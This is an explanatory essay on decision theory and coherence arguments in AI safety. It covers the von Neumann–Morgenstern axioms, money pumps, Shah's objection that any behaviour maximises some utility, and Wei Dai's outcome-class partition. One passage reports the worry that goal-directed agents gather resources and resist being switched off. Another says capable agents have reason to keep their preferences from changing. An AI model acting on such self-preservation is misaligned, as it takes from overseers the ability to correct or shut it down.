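# Preferences over classes of outcomes, and whether selection removes incoherent behaviour in AI agents

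## What are outcomes, preferences and coherence?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that chooses between options, usually a person, though the same mathematics applies to a firm or a computer program. The orthodox version of decision theory is expected utility theory, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of a choice. Under this theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability.

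Some researchers who worry about advanced AI use the theory differently, to predict how a very capable artificial agent would behave before anyone has built one. They argue, roughly, that strong optimisation removes behaviour that wastes what an agent values, and that an agent free of such waste will act as if it maximised expected utility. They call such an agent coherent. More exactly, an agent is coherent over a stated set of outcomes if some assignment of utilities to those outcomes reproduces all of its preferences as comparisons of expected utility. Most of the dispute is about the phrase "over a stated set of outcomes".

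### States, trajectories and policies

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A trajectory, which many authors call a history, is the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

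Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, shows how these pieces combine. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's model of the world gives every trajectory a probability. For an agent that sees each state directly, the probability of a trajectory two steps long is

p(s₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂).

The first factor is the chance that the world starts in state s₁. The factors marked π are the chances that the policy picks actions a₁ and a₂, given the records h₁ and h₂, and T is the chance that the first action leads from s₁ to s₂. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Even a toy world with ten states, four actions and twenty steps has 40²⁰ trajectories, about 10³².

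An outcome is whatever an agent has preferences over. It may be a state, a trajectory or a set of trajectories, and the choice affects which goals an agent can have. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. This goal is about the trajectory, because no snapshot of the world is enough to determine whether the author succeeded. The records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged.

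### Four axioms and a theorem

The notation A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. If neither holds, the agent does not rank the pair, and its preferences are incomplete.

Since results are seldom certain, the theory compares lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the probabilities sum to one. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences over lotteries, which textbooks now usually present as four axioms:

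1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank every pair.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Strict preferences never run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Nothing is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else at any probability, however small.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was.

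None of these is beyond dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks, against completeness, whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Against continuity, many people say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10. (The same people, the entry adds, would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill.)

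Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the axioms and expected utility come to the same thing. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over it. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o).

L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The utility function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b. The mathematics is settled, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

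A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how far apart their utilities are. If one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5, a coin toss over the first pair averages 3 and a coin toss over the second averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged but lifts the second average to 5, above the first. Preferences between lotteries fix the distances as well as the order, which the Stanford entry illustrates with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. If the person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

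We can use these three numbers to work out the person's preferences between lotteries they haven't been asked about. A lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff, a 30% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.725. This is slightly less than Bangkok's 0.75, so a person who satisfies the axioms will choose a certain trip to Bangkok over the lottery. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lottery would score 3.9 and Bangkok 4, so the person would still choose Bangkok.

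Real people often don't fit this description. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
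| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 because it is safe, but prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4 because the extra risk there looks slight. No utilities for the sums of money can produce both preferences. The first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse. The last column is the same for both gambles in each pair, so the independence axiom requires the person to ignore it. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

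### The taxi cycle

So far nothing has shown that breaking an axiom leaves anyone worse off. People usually suggest that it does by telling a story about trades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, tells one in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, adapting an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

An agent in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it pays another $50 to go there. But it also prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it pays a third $50 and ends up where it began, $150 poorer and perhaps ready to repeat the trip. These three preferences violate transitivity. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a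 higher number than San Jose, which would make Berkeley's number higher than itself.

A money pump is a series of trades like this one, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with less than it could have kept for free. The round trip is also a dominated strategy, which means that some other available plan is never worse and is better in at least one case, by the standard in use. Here, the better plan is to stay in Berkeley. Yudkowsky is explicit that this verdict assumes the agent has a coherent preference for money, or for what money buys, alongside its muddled preferences about cities.

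A strategy can be dominated without involving money or an obvious cycle of trades. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. If apples are worth anything to her, she would have done better to make no trades, regardless of how much she values an orange relative to an apple.

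These stories are illustrations, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that a theorem needs a proof and that his essay doesn't contain one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a proof, but it is about something else. It is a representation theorem, which shows that preferences can be described in terms of expected utility if and only if they have a certain structure. It doesn't mention trades, prices or losses. If an agent breaks one of the axioms, the theorem implies only that no utility function over those outcomes describes the agent.

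Showing that such an agent suffers a loss takes further premises. The agent must be willing to trade whenever it prefers what is on offer. Someone, or something in the environment, must offer the right trades in the right order, and the agent must accept them one by one without changing course. As Ngo points out, the theorem also concerns preferences at a single instant, among outcomes of which only one will happen, whereas the taxi cycle is behaviour observed over time. Calling such behaviour "coherent" therefore requires a new definition, which must specify what the outcomes are.

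### Outcome classes

The taxi story assumes that the agent ends "where it began", a premise so natural that it is easy to miss. This is literally false, because the agent is an hour or two older and remembers three taxi rides, and the sun has moved. The story works because the reader ignores those differences and counts every way of being in Berkeley as one outcome.

An outcome class is a set of trajectories that someone treats as the same outcome. A partition divides all the trajectories into such classes, with each trajectory in exactly one. The following example extends one about weekend drinks in the Stanford entry. Let an afternoon stand for a whole trajectory, and suppose that afternoons differ only in the drink (lemonade or cocoa), the weather (hot or cold) and the cup (blue or white). Sorting the eight possible trajectories by drink gives a coarse partition of two classes with four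 trajectories in each. Sorting by drink and weather gives a finer one, with four classes of two. The finest partition puts each trajectory in a class of its own. "Afternoons with lemonade" and "hot afternoons" do not make a partition, because some afternoons belong to both and some to neither.

Suppose a person chooses lemonade over cocoa on a hot afternoon and cocoa over lemonade on a cold one. If we classify outcomes only by drink, as the coarse partition does, this person strictly prefers lemonade to cocoa and cocoa to lemonade, so no utilities for the two classes fit these choices. The same choices are consistent if we classify outcomes by both drink and weather, because "lemonade in the heat" and "lemonade in the cold" are then separate outcomes with separate utilities. Most people would readily pick the better description, but they would do so using what they know about drinks, because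 the axioms don't determine which partition to use.

The people in Allais's experiment can make the same move. Someone who wins nothing in gamble 1 has given up a certain $2,400 and may strongly regret it, whereas someone who wins nothing in gamble 3 was always likely to win nothing. If that difference matters to the person, then "$0 after refusing a sure $2,400" and plain "$0" are different outcomes, and the preferences are no longer inconsistent. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, requires each outcome to specify everything that matters to how the agent evaluates it.

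The taxi passenger's round trip is a waste of $150 if we classify trajectories only by the agent's final city and remaining money. But if we also classify them by route, the agent may simply like going round in circles.

Yudkowsky argued more broadly on Arbital that strong and general optimisation will remove wasteful behaviour like this passenger's if it is easy to detect. The pressure could come from training, from programmers who notice the waste or from the agent's own efforts to change itself. Sufficiently optimised agents should therefore appear coherent to us, meaning that we could not predict any particular violation of coherence. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that one can rationalise any behaviour as maximising some expected utility. Ngo thought Shah was broadly right but that the matter was more complicated, because whether behaviour can be rationalised this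 way depends on the set of outcomes. Yudkowsky's claim therefore leaves open the set of outcomes over which optimised agents will appear coherent.

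## Why can any behaviour be described as maximising expected utility?

Shah published his objection in 2018, and it rests on a short construction. Take any agent and suppose that we know its whole policy. Then define a utility function U over each history h and next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step. No policy can collect more, so the agent maximises expected utility. This argument applies to any agent, whatever it does, including a chess program or a thermostat.

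### A robot that twitches

One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose it twitches three times, each time left (L) or right (R). It has 2³ = 8 possible trajectories: LLL, LLR, LRL, LRR, RLL, RLR, RRL and RRR. We watch the robot and see LRL, so we give LRL a utility of 1 and the other seven trajectories a utility of 0.

The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that it produces LRL. If the robot follows a fixed rule, its policy produces LRL with certainty and scores 1, whereas tossing a fair coin before each twitch would score 1/8. If we had seen RRR instead, we would have assigned the utility of 1 to RRR, and the robot would still have maximised expected utility.

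If the robot really does toss a coin, we can give a utility of 1 to every trajectory its policy might produce and 0 to the rest. All eight trajectories then have a utility of 1, so the robot maximises expected utility whatever it does.

Shah noted that the idea was not new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper on training AI agents from human feedback, uses a version of it to argue that some reward function would make an optimal agent behave as its users intend. Let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves this way. If H isn't empty, one such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. This argument doesn't show whether a machine could represent that function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

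David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, pointed out that Shah's formula can fail if some trajectories end early. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch left first, which snaps a cable and ends the trajectory, but if it had somehow twitched right first, it would have twitched right twice more. Shah's formula gives the robot 1 for its only twitch. A policy of twitching right three times gets 0 for the first twitch, then 1 for each of the other two, because the robot would have done the same after that history. The total is 2, so the robot's own policy is no longer the best.

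Krueger's fix is to give no reward on any step after the first departure from the policy. The robot then receives 1 and the rival policy receives 0. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed trajectories that never end, for which either version works.

### What Shah wanted to show

The construction doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem's continuity and independence axioms impose little constraint when each action has one known result, which leaves the completeness and transitivity axioms. When the outcomes are whole trajectories, we see the agent produce only one of them, and we can always write down a transitive ranking with that one at the top.

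Shah argued that we can't infer that an agent is dangerous just because it maximises expected utility. Many people worry that such an agent would gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Shah replied that these worries apply to goal-directed agents, meaning agents whose behaviour seems aimed at bringing something about. He deliberately left the term to intuition. If every possible agent maximises expected utility for some utility function, then knowing that an agent does so doesn't help us determine whether it is goal-directed.

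A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply, because a breakdown would stop the twitching, but a robot that merely twitches takes no such precautions. If it breaks down after the second twitch, we can say that it was maximising a utility function that gives 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, because it makes no trades and has no preferences in the everyday sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise says that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

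Shah thought that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, so the example also applies to the intelligent machines that people worry about. The robot might contain an excellent model of the world, from which an observer could read off accurate predictions, but the model would have no influence on what the robot does. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about utility.

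*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but objects that a utility function fitted in this way predicts nothing in advance. After the robot has twitched left and then right, a function that gives 1 to LRL and a function that gives 1 to LRR fit equally well, so we know no more about the third twitch than before. By contrast, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can often guess its next move, which is far easier than working through its code by hand.

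The essay therefore suggests calling a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" can mean the method that takes the least time and computation, or the method used by the shortest program that predicts the system. The twitching robot fails the second test because a program that models the whole world and then selects the twitch with the highest utility would be longer than one that just prints the twitches.

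Shah replied that he had already suggested something similar, but that using it as an argument for danger would also count harmless systems as dangerous. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His objection seems right for the first meaning of "best", which depends on who is predicting. The second meaning depends much less on the observer, though it depends somewhat on the programming language.

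### Preferences over states and over trajectories

If coherence is too easy to satisfy when outcomes are trajectories, the obvious remedy is to define outcomes differently. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* compares two ways of extending coherence from preferences at an instant to behaviour over time.

In the first, the agent has preferences over states. A reward function R gives each state a number, which doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The value of taking action a in state s is the expected reward of the next state plus the expected value of acting as well as possible from then on:

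Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T gives their probabilities, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An agent's observed behaviour is coherent if there is some R for which every action we saw it take had the highest value available. (Ngo assumes an unlimited future in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and sets aside the infinite sums that this can produce.)

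In the second, the agent has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are trajectories. Taking an action means choosing one of these lotteries, and its probabilities also depend on what the agent will do later. So an agent's behaviour is coherent if we can find a policy and a coherent set of preferences that together fit every choice we have seen.

The agent in the taxi cycle is incoherent under the first definition but coherent under the second. For the first, assume that each city is a state, that the agent also values money, and that it could have stayed in any of the three cities. If the cities have unequal rewards, the agent at some point left a city with the highest reward for one with a lower reward. If the rewards are equal, it spent $150 on nothing. Under the second definition, the agent is coherent because it may just like going round in circles. Since Yudkowsky uses the cycle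 as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have had preferences over trajectories in mind.

Preferences over states leave out many ordinary goals. Ngo's thousand-year book is one example, and Shah gave him another: a musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The final moment can look and feel the same in both cases, so the musician must care about the trajectory. Ngo thinks the same is true of people who care about following moral rules or acting virtuously, which almost everyone does to some extent. Some designs for safe AI also depend on trajectories. Eric Drexler, for example, has proposed building AI as a collection of services that each use limited time and resources, and a time limit on a task is not a feature of any single state.

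One objection is that the laws of physics are reversible, so the present state of the universe in principle contains a full record of its past. Ngo answers that predictions about advanced AI shouldn't depend on physics at that level. Besides, if each state did contain its whole history, preferences over states would allow as much behaviour as preferences over trajectories do.

Ngo thinks the trajectory version is trivial and so cannot support the claim that agents will appear coherent. The claim would then have to rest on the state version, but no coherence theorem shows that preferences must be over states. Someone who expects advanced AI to be coherent in the state version's sense needs a separate argument that it will care about states, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

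### Further trouble for states

Even if an agent cares only about states, we may learn very little from its behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between two options can reasonably take either. If R gives every state the same number, the agent is indifferent between all its options, so any sequence of actions is coherent. Ngo doubts that a superintelligent machine would be indifferent to most of its effects, and suggests excluding preferences with too much indifference, though someone would then have to decide where to set the limit.

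Beliefs create a similar problem. Real agents don't know exactly what state the world is in, so we can ask only that they do what is best given their beliefs, which we can't read directly from their behaviour. Suppose we call an agent coherent if some prior belief, updated in the standard way as evidence arrives, would make each of its actions look best to it. Such a prior exists for any limited run of actions. The taxi passenger may have started out certain that a stranger gives a fortune to anyone who completes the circuit a hundred times, and one circuit is no evidence against that. We could require the prior to be "reasonable", but people don't agree on what that means.

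As in the taxi story, the agent never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most of us would call this inconsistent, but the second offer leads to a slightly different state, in which the person has an ice cream and remembers having refused one. No axiom requires an agent to ignore that memory, and ignoring every such difference would be unwise, because an agent that visits a bad place and comes back may have learned something very useful.

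Ngo also considered agents whose preferences change over time, which no coherence theorem rules out. He gave this possibility less weight because a highly capable agent has a strong reason to keep its current preferences. The better it is at getting what it wants, the more it would lose, by its current standards, if its preferences changed.

### What the axioms still rule out

When outcomes are trajectories, fitting a utility function to behaviour is trivial, because every policy maximises some utility function. The axioms still have content, because they impose a much stronger condition than this. They require an agent's preferences to be consistent across all the choices it might face, including those it never will.

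Transitivity rules out most possible patterns of strict preference over the three-twitch robot's eight trajectories. The trajectories form 28 pairs, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to prefer one trajectory in each pair. Only 8! = 40,320 of these are transitive, roughly one in 6,700. Lotteries add further constraints. Suppose an agent prefers LRL to LLL, but prefers a coin toss between LLL and RRR to a coin toss between LRL and RRR. This violates independence, so no utilities for the eight trajectories can represent both preferences.

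So an agent can be incoherent even when every detail of an outcome counts. We can't discover this by watching it twitch, because one run reveals only three of the choices it might have faced. This is one reason Katja Grace argues, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence depends on an agent's inner preferences as well as its behaviour.

We can learn more from behaviour if there are fewer outcomes than trajectories. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, the agent can move between any two of them at each step, and its policy is always to stay put. For this policy to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, because an agent in A at the last step stays there although it could move to B. B must also be worth at least as much as A, because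 an agent in B stays too. The same reasoning applies to C, so all three states must have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

By the theorem, the policies like this are exactly those whose choices reveal inconsistent preferences linking all the final states, and some such policies exist. The line between acceptable and excessive indifference is sharp here, because the theorem excludes only the case of equal values. But applying it requires knowing the whole policy, since a single run that starts and ends in A is consistent with liking A best. Someone must also decide that only the final state counts. Wei Dai replied to Ngo with a more general way of treating different trajectories as the same outcome.

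Another approach is to measure coherence by degrees. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, a 2024 project that Ngo mentored, proposes a preliminary definition based on how likely a policy is to arise if one picks a reward function uniformly at random and then a policy to suit it. This procedure would be unlikely to produce a policy that fits only a few contrived reward functions, even if it fits them perfectly.

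### Ngo's conclusion

In 2019 Ngo recommended that we stop using formal coherence to predict what real agents will do. Ngo argued that we would have to add several conditions to make Yudkowsky's claim a substantial one about preferences over states. We would have to classify outcomes by the features humans consider important, exclude features that are inherently spread over time, and assume that the agent has a reasonable prior and isn't indifferent between too many options. The theorems don't include these conditions, so we couldn't cite them to support the resulting claim.

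Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, although he still stood by the essay's general argument. He proposed talking about Shah's goal-directedness instead. That notion is also subjective, but openly so, and it doesn't rule out any of the goals people actually have.

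## Can grouping outcomes into classes make coherence testable?

Ngo published *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* in February 2019. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky's argument could be rescued by defining outcomes as something other than states or whole trajectories.

As Wei Dai understood the argument, an optimisation process will tend to notice and fix incoherent behaviour in the agents it produces, because the behaviour is likely to cause a clear loss from the process's point of view. The outcomes should therefore be combinations of the properties that optimisation processes in our world might care about. Wei Dai defined them with a partition: two trajectories belong to the same class if and only if no optimisation process in our light-cone is likely to distinguish between them in any way. (Our light-cone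 is the part of the universe that we could affect, or that could affect us, without anything travelling faster than light.)

An optimisation process in this sense, or selector for short, is any process that changes or chooses agents by their results. Training, developers, markets and natural selection are all selectors. A selector distinguishes two trajectories if it would treat the agent differently after one than after the other.

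### The twitching robot again

Wei Dai's example is an agent that twitches according to some random sequence R. Whether the agent follows R exactly is unlikely to affect any selector's choice, so any class that contains a trajectory with R also contains one with a different sequence, R′. A utility function over classes must give both trajectories the same utility. It therefore can't do what Shah's construction requires, which is to give the highest utility to all the trajectories with R and to no others.

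The robot that twitches left or right three times has eight possible trajectories. If the direction makes no difference to any selector, all eight fall into one class with one utility, so every policy has the same expected utility. The robot then maximises expected utility, but only in the trivial sense that any policy would.

The partition has more effect when selectors care about the outcome. Suppose that two left twitches in a row knock a vase off a table, and that selectors care about the vase. LLL, LLR and RLL break it and the other five trajectories don't, so there are two classes. A robot that always produces LRL maximises expected utility as long as an intact vase is worth at least as much as a broken one. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each twitch breaks the vase with probability 3/8, although it could have guaranteed either outcome. Its policy is optimal only if the two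 classes have equal utility. If we learn from other choices that the robot prefers the vase intact, we have found an inconsistency that the finest partition would have hidden.

### An argument about facts

Ngo answered by quoting Shah's point that no theorem rules out truly strange utility functions, and that only facts about the builders of agents do. Ngo added that if the argument rests on facts about which goals to expect, appealing to coherence doesn't help much.

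Ngo's essay began with Shah's complaint that any behaviour can be rationalised. Wei Dai pointed out a reasonable reading of "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" that avoids this complaint, but didn't defend the whole argument. Wei Dai wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw, and suggested settling that before judging the strategy. Yudkowsky might simply have found it interesting that we can predict this much about such agents.

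Shah joined the discussion to explain why the conclusion mattered. If mathematics guarantees that any intelligent agent maximises expected utility, then the only way to influence a superintelligent AI is through its utility function, and we can discard any safety method that works differently. Shah objected that the guarantee is true but has no content. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed it for all intelligent agents, only for highly optimised ones. Yudkowsky had described a possible exception, in which people run fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from improving itself. He estimated a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have been under strong, general optimisation pressure.

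Shah accepted that Yudkowsky drew this distinction but wasn't sure what it was meant to capture. Known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, already seemed highly optimised to Shah. This uncertainty affects the partition too, because we can't draw the classes without knowing which processes count as optimisation.

Shah and Ngo are right that the rescued argument needs facts about selectors, which no theorem supplies. Coherence is still useful, because if we can learn from those facts which differences between outcomes matter, we can use the axioms to work out which patterns of choice are inconsistent, and then look for those patterns.

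No one in the discussion tried to use the partition this way before the topic changed. The analysis below is an attempt to do so, and its examples and repairs are not Wei Dai's or Shah's.

### Why classes help

Suppose a tester runs an agent three times, resetting it after each run, and offers it a choice of two fruits each time. The agent takes an apple (A) over a banana (B), a banana over a cherry (C), and a cherry over an apple.

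| Run | Menu, by fruit | Menu, in full detail | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | A in run 1, or B in run 1 | A |
| 2 | B or C | B in run 2, or C in run 2 | B |
| 3 | A or C | A in run 3, or C in run 3 | C |

If selectors care only about which fruit the agent ends up with, there are three classes, and each appears on two menus. Under the definition of revealed preference in *Choice and Market Design* (2021), an agent reveals a preference for x over y if it chooses x from some menu that also contains y, and the preference is strict if it does not also choose y from that menu. Here the strict preferences form a cycle, so the utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

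If we describe the outcomes in full detail, the three menus contain six outcomes and share none. We can give a utility of 1 to each outcome the agent chose and 0 to each it refused, and none of its choices contradict this. Further runs wouldn't help us test coherence, because every new menu would bring two new outcomes.

The same thing happens if the agent makes all three choices in one continuous run. Its complete trajectory is apple, banana, cherry. At the first choice it gives up the trajectories that start with banana, at the second those that start with apple, cherry, and at the third the one that goes apple, banana, apple. It never gets another chance at a trajectory it has refused, so no later choice can conflict with an earlier one. Philosophers call describing outcomes in this much detail fine individuation, and some worry that it makes the axioms trivial.

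Classes also make lotteries easier to compare. The four gambles in Allais's experiment all pay $0, $2,400 or $2,500. Suppose the selector is a firm that keeps or dismisses traders based only on their profits. Regret at refusing a sure $2,400 then doesn't put equal payoffs in different classes, so a trader who makes the common pair of choices violates independence. If the firm also dismisses traders who brood over their losses, winning nothing after refusing a sure prize may belong to a different class from winning nothing otherwise, in which case the violation disappears.

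The economist Amartya Sen gave a simpler example of how the description of the options affects whether choices look consistent. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in a basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between having an apple and having nothing, but the guest just doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Others have replied that a full description of the options, including whether an apple is the last one, would remove the apparent inconsistency.

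Both sides need a way to decide which features to include. Wei Dai's partition includes the features that matter to selectors. If hosts stop inviting people who take the last apple, taking it belongs to a different class from taking one of two, and the guest is coherent.

### Why one run is not enough

Even if we group trajectories into classes, we can still describe a single run as maximising expected utility. Suppose we classify the taxi passenger's possible trajectories by final city and money spent. The passenger ends up in the class "Berkeley, $150 spent" but could have ended up in "Berkeley, nothing spent". If we apply Shah's construction to classes, giving "Berkeley, $150 spent" a utility of 1 and every other class 0, the passenger has maximised expected utility.

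Ngo had pointed out that indifference could explain apparently incoherent preferences over states. It could explain even the three circular choices of fruit, because the agent might have picked arbitrarily each time. Repeating each choice a hundred times wouldn't rule out indifference, because an indifferent agent might break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the fruit on the left.

We can rule out indifference if each choice has a cost that we know the agent would rather avoid. Suppose it starts the first run with a banana and pays a cent to exchange it for an apple. In the second run it pays a cent to exchange a cherry for a banana, and in the third it pays a cent to exchange an apple for a cherry. Write A⁻ for having an apple and a cent less, and likewise for the other fruits. The utilities would then have to satisfy

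u(A⁻) ≥ u(B) > u(B⁻) ≥ u(C) > u(C⁻) ≥ u(A) > u(A⁻).

Each ≥ comes from the agent's choices, and each > comes from the assumption that, with the same fruit, the agent strictly prefers to have the extra cent. The chain ends with the outcome it started from, so no assignment of utilities can satisfy it. But if we drop the assumption about money, giving all six outcomes the same utility satisfies every remaining condition.

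The partition specifies which trajectories count as the same outcome but not which classes are better, so it can't provide this assumption. We could instead use the selectors' rankings and say that a firm prefers more money to less. That would show that the agent's behaviour is wasteful by the firm's standard, but an agent that doesn't care about money would still be coherent.

A test of coherence therefore needs several choices with shared outcomes, at least one loss that matters to the agent, and selectors that can detect that loss. If no selector is likely to distinguish an apple from an apple and one cent less, the partition puts the two in the same class, and the lost cent no longer counts as evidence against indifference.

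### Differences too small to notice

A deeper problem is that small differences can prevent Wei Dai's definition from producing a partition. Suppose the only selector is a developer who compares runs by how much electricity they use and overlooks differences of less than 10 watt-hours. The developer can't distinguish a run that uses 100 watt-hours from one that uses 106, or one that uses 106 from one that uses 112, but can distinguish 100 from 112. By the definition, the middle run belongs to the same class as each of the others, while the other two belong to different classes. This is impossible if each run belongs to exactly one class, as a partition requires.

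"Not likely to distinguish" isn't transitive. Because of the word "likely", this would be true even if selectors could notice differences of any size. Suppose that two trajectories differ in 1,000 details, that selectors have an independent 0.1% chance of noticing each difference, and that "likely" means more than 50%. We can get from the first trajectory to the second by changing one detail at a time, and selectors aren't likely to notice any single change. But the chance that they notice at least one of the 1,000 differences between the first trajectory and the second is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

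Money pumps depend on small losses adding up. A selector that doesn't penalize the loss of one cent may well penalize the loss of a dollar after a hundred trades.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have run into this problem when simplifying an environment by grouping similar states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares simplifications by the values they assign to actions and calls two similar if those values differ by at most ε. When the values are only estimates, a gap of ε between the estimates may correspond to a gap of 3ε between the true values, as we would expect if each estimate could be wrong by ε. Similarity is therefore not transitive, although many of the orderings that the work builds on similarity require transitivity.

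One response is to put any two trajectories in the same class if a chain of unnoticeable steps connects them, but this would defeat the purpose of the partition. In the electricity example, a run that uses 100 watt-hours would be in the same class as one that uses 10,000, as long as there were enough possible runs in between, even though the developer could easily tell them apart.

A better repair replaces "likely to distinguish" with equal scores. Let each selector i have a scoring function fᵢ, which assigns a number to every trajectory. Two trajectories t and t′ belong to the same class if and only if

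fᵢ(t) = fᵢ(t′) for every selector i.

Grouping outcomes by equal score always gives a partition, because equality is transitive. It also works when scores are crude. If the only selector is a training process that marks each attempt right or wrong, there are exactly two classes. An agent can still be incoherent over two classes, because no utilities fit an agent that prefers a 50% chance of being right to both a 40% chance and a 60% chance.

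But if scores are precise, requiring exact equality may group almost nothing. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment on grouping states by the values of their actions. In a randomly generated environment with 100 states, no two states had identical values, so a tolerance of zero left all 100 separate. Selectors that measure time or electricity to many decimal places would likewise keep trajectories separate, and Shah's construction would apply again.

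Abel sorts values into buckets of width d, which restores transitivity while allowing some tolerance. Applied to a selector's scores, two trajectories t and t′ match if ⌈f(t)/d⌉ = ⌈f(t′)/d⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With buckets of 10 watt-hours, runs that use 101 and 110 watt-hours match, but runs that use 110 and 111 don't, although they are much closer together.

Abel proves limits on the harm from these arbitrary boundaries when the buckets are used to group states. The best policy that treats all the states in a group alike falls short of the best policy overall by at most 2d·RMax/(1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest reward available at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Buckets also produce at most 2ⁿ times as many groups as the smallest number possible with the same tolerance, where n is the number of actions,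 so four actions give at most 16 times as many.

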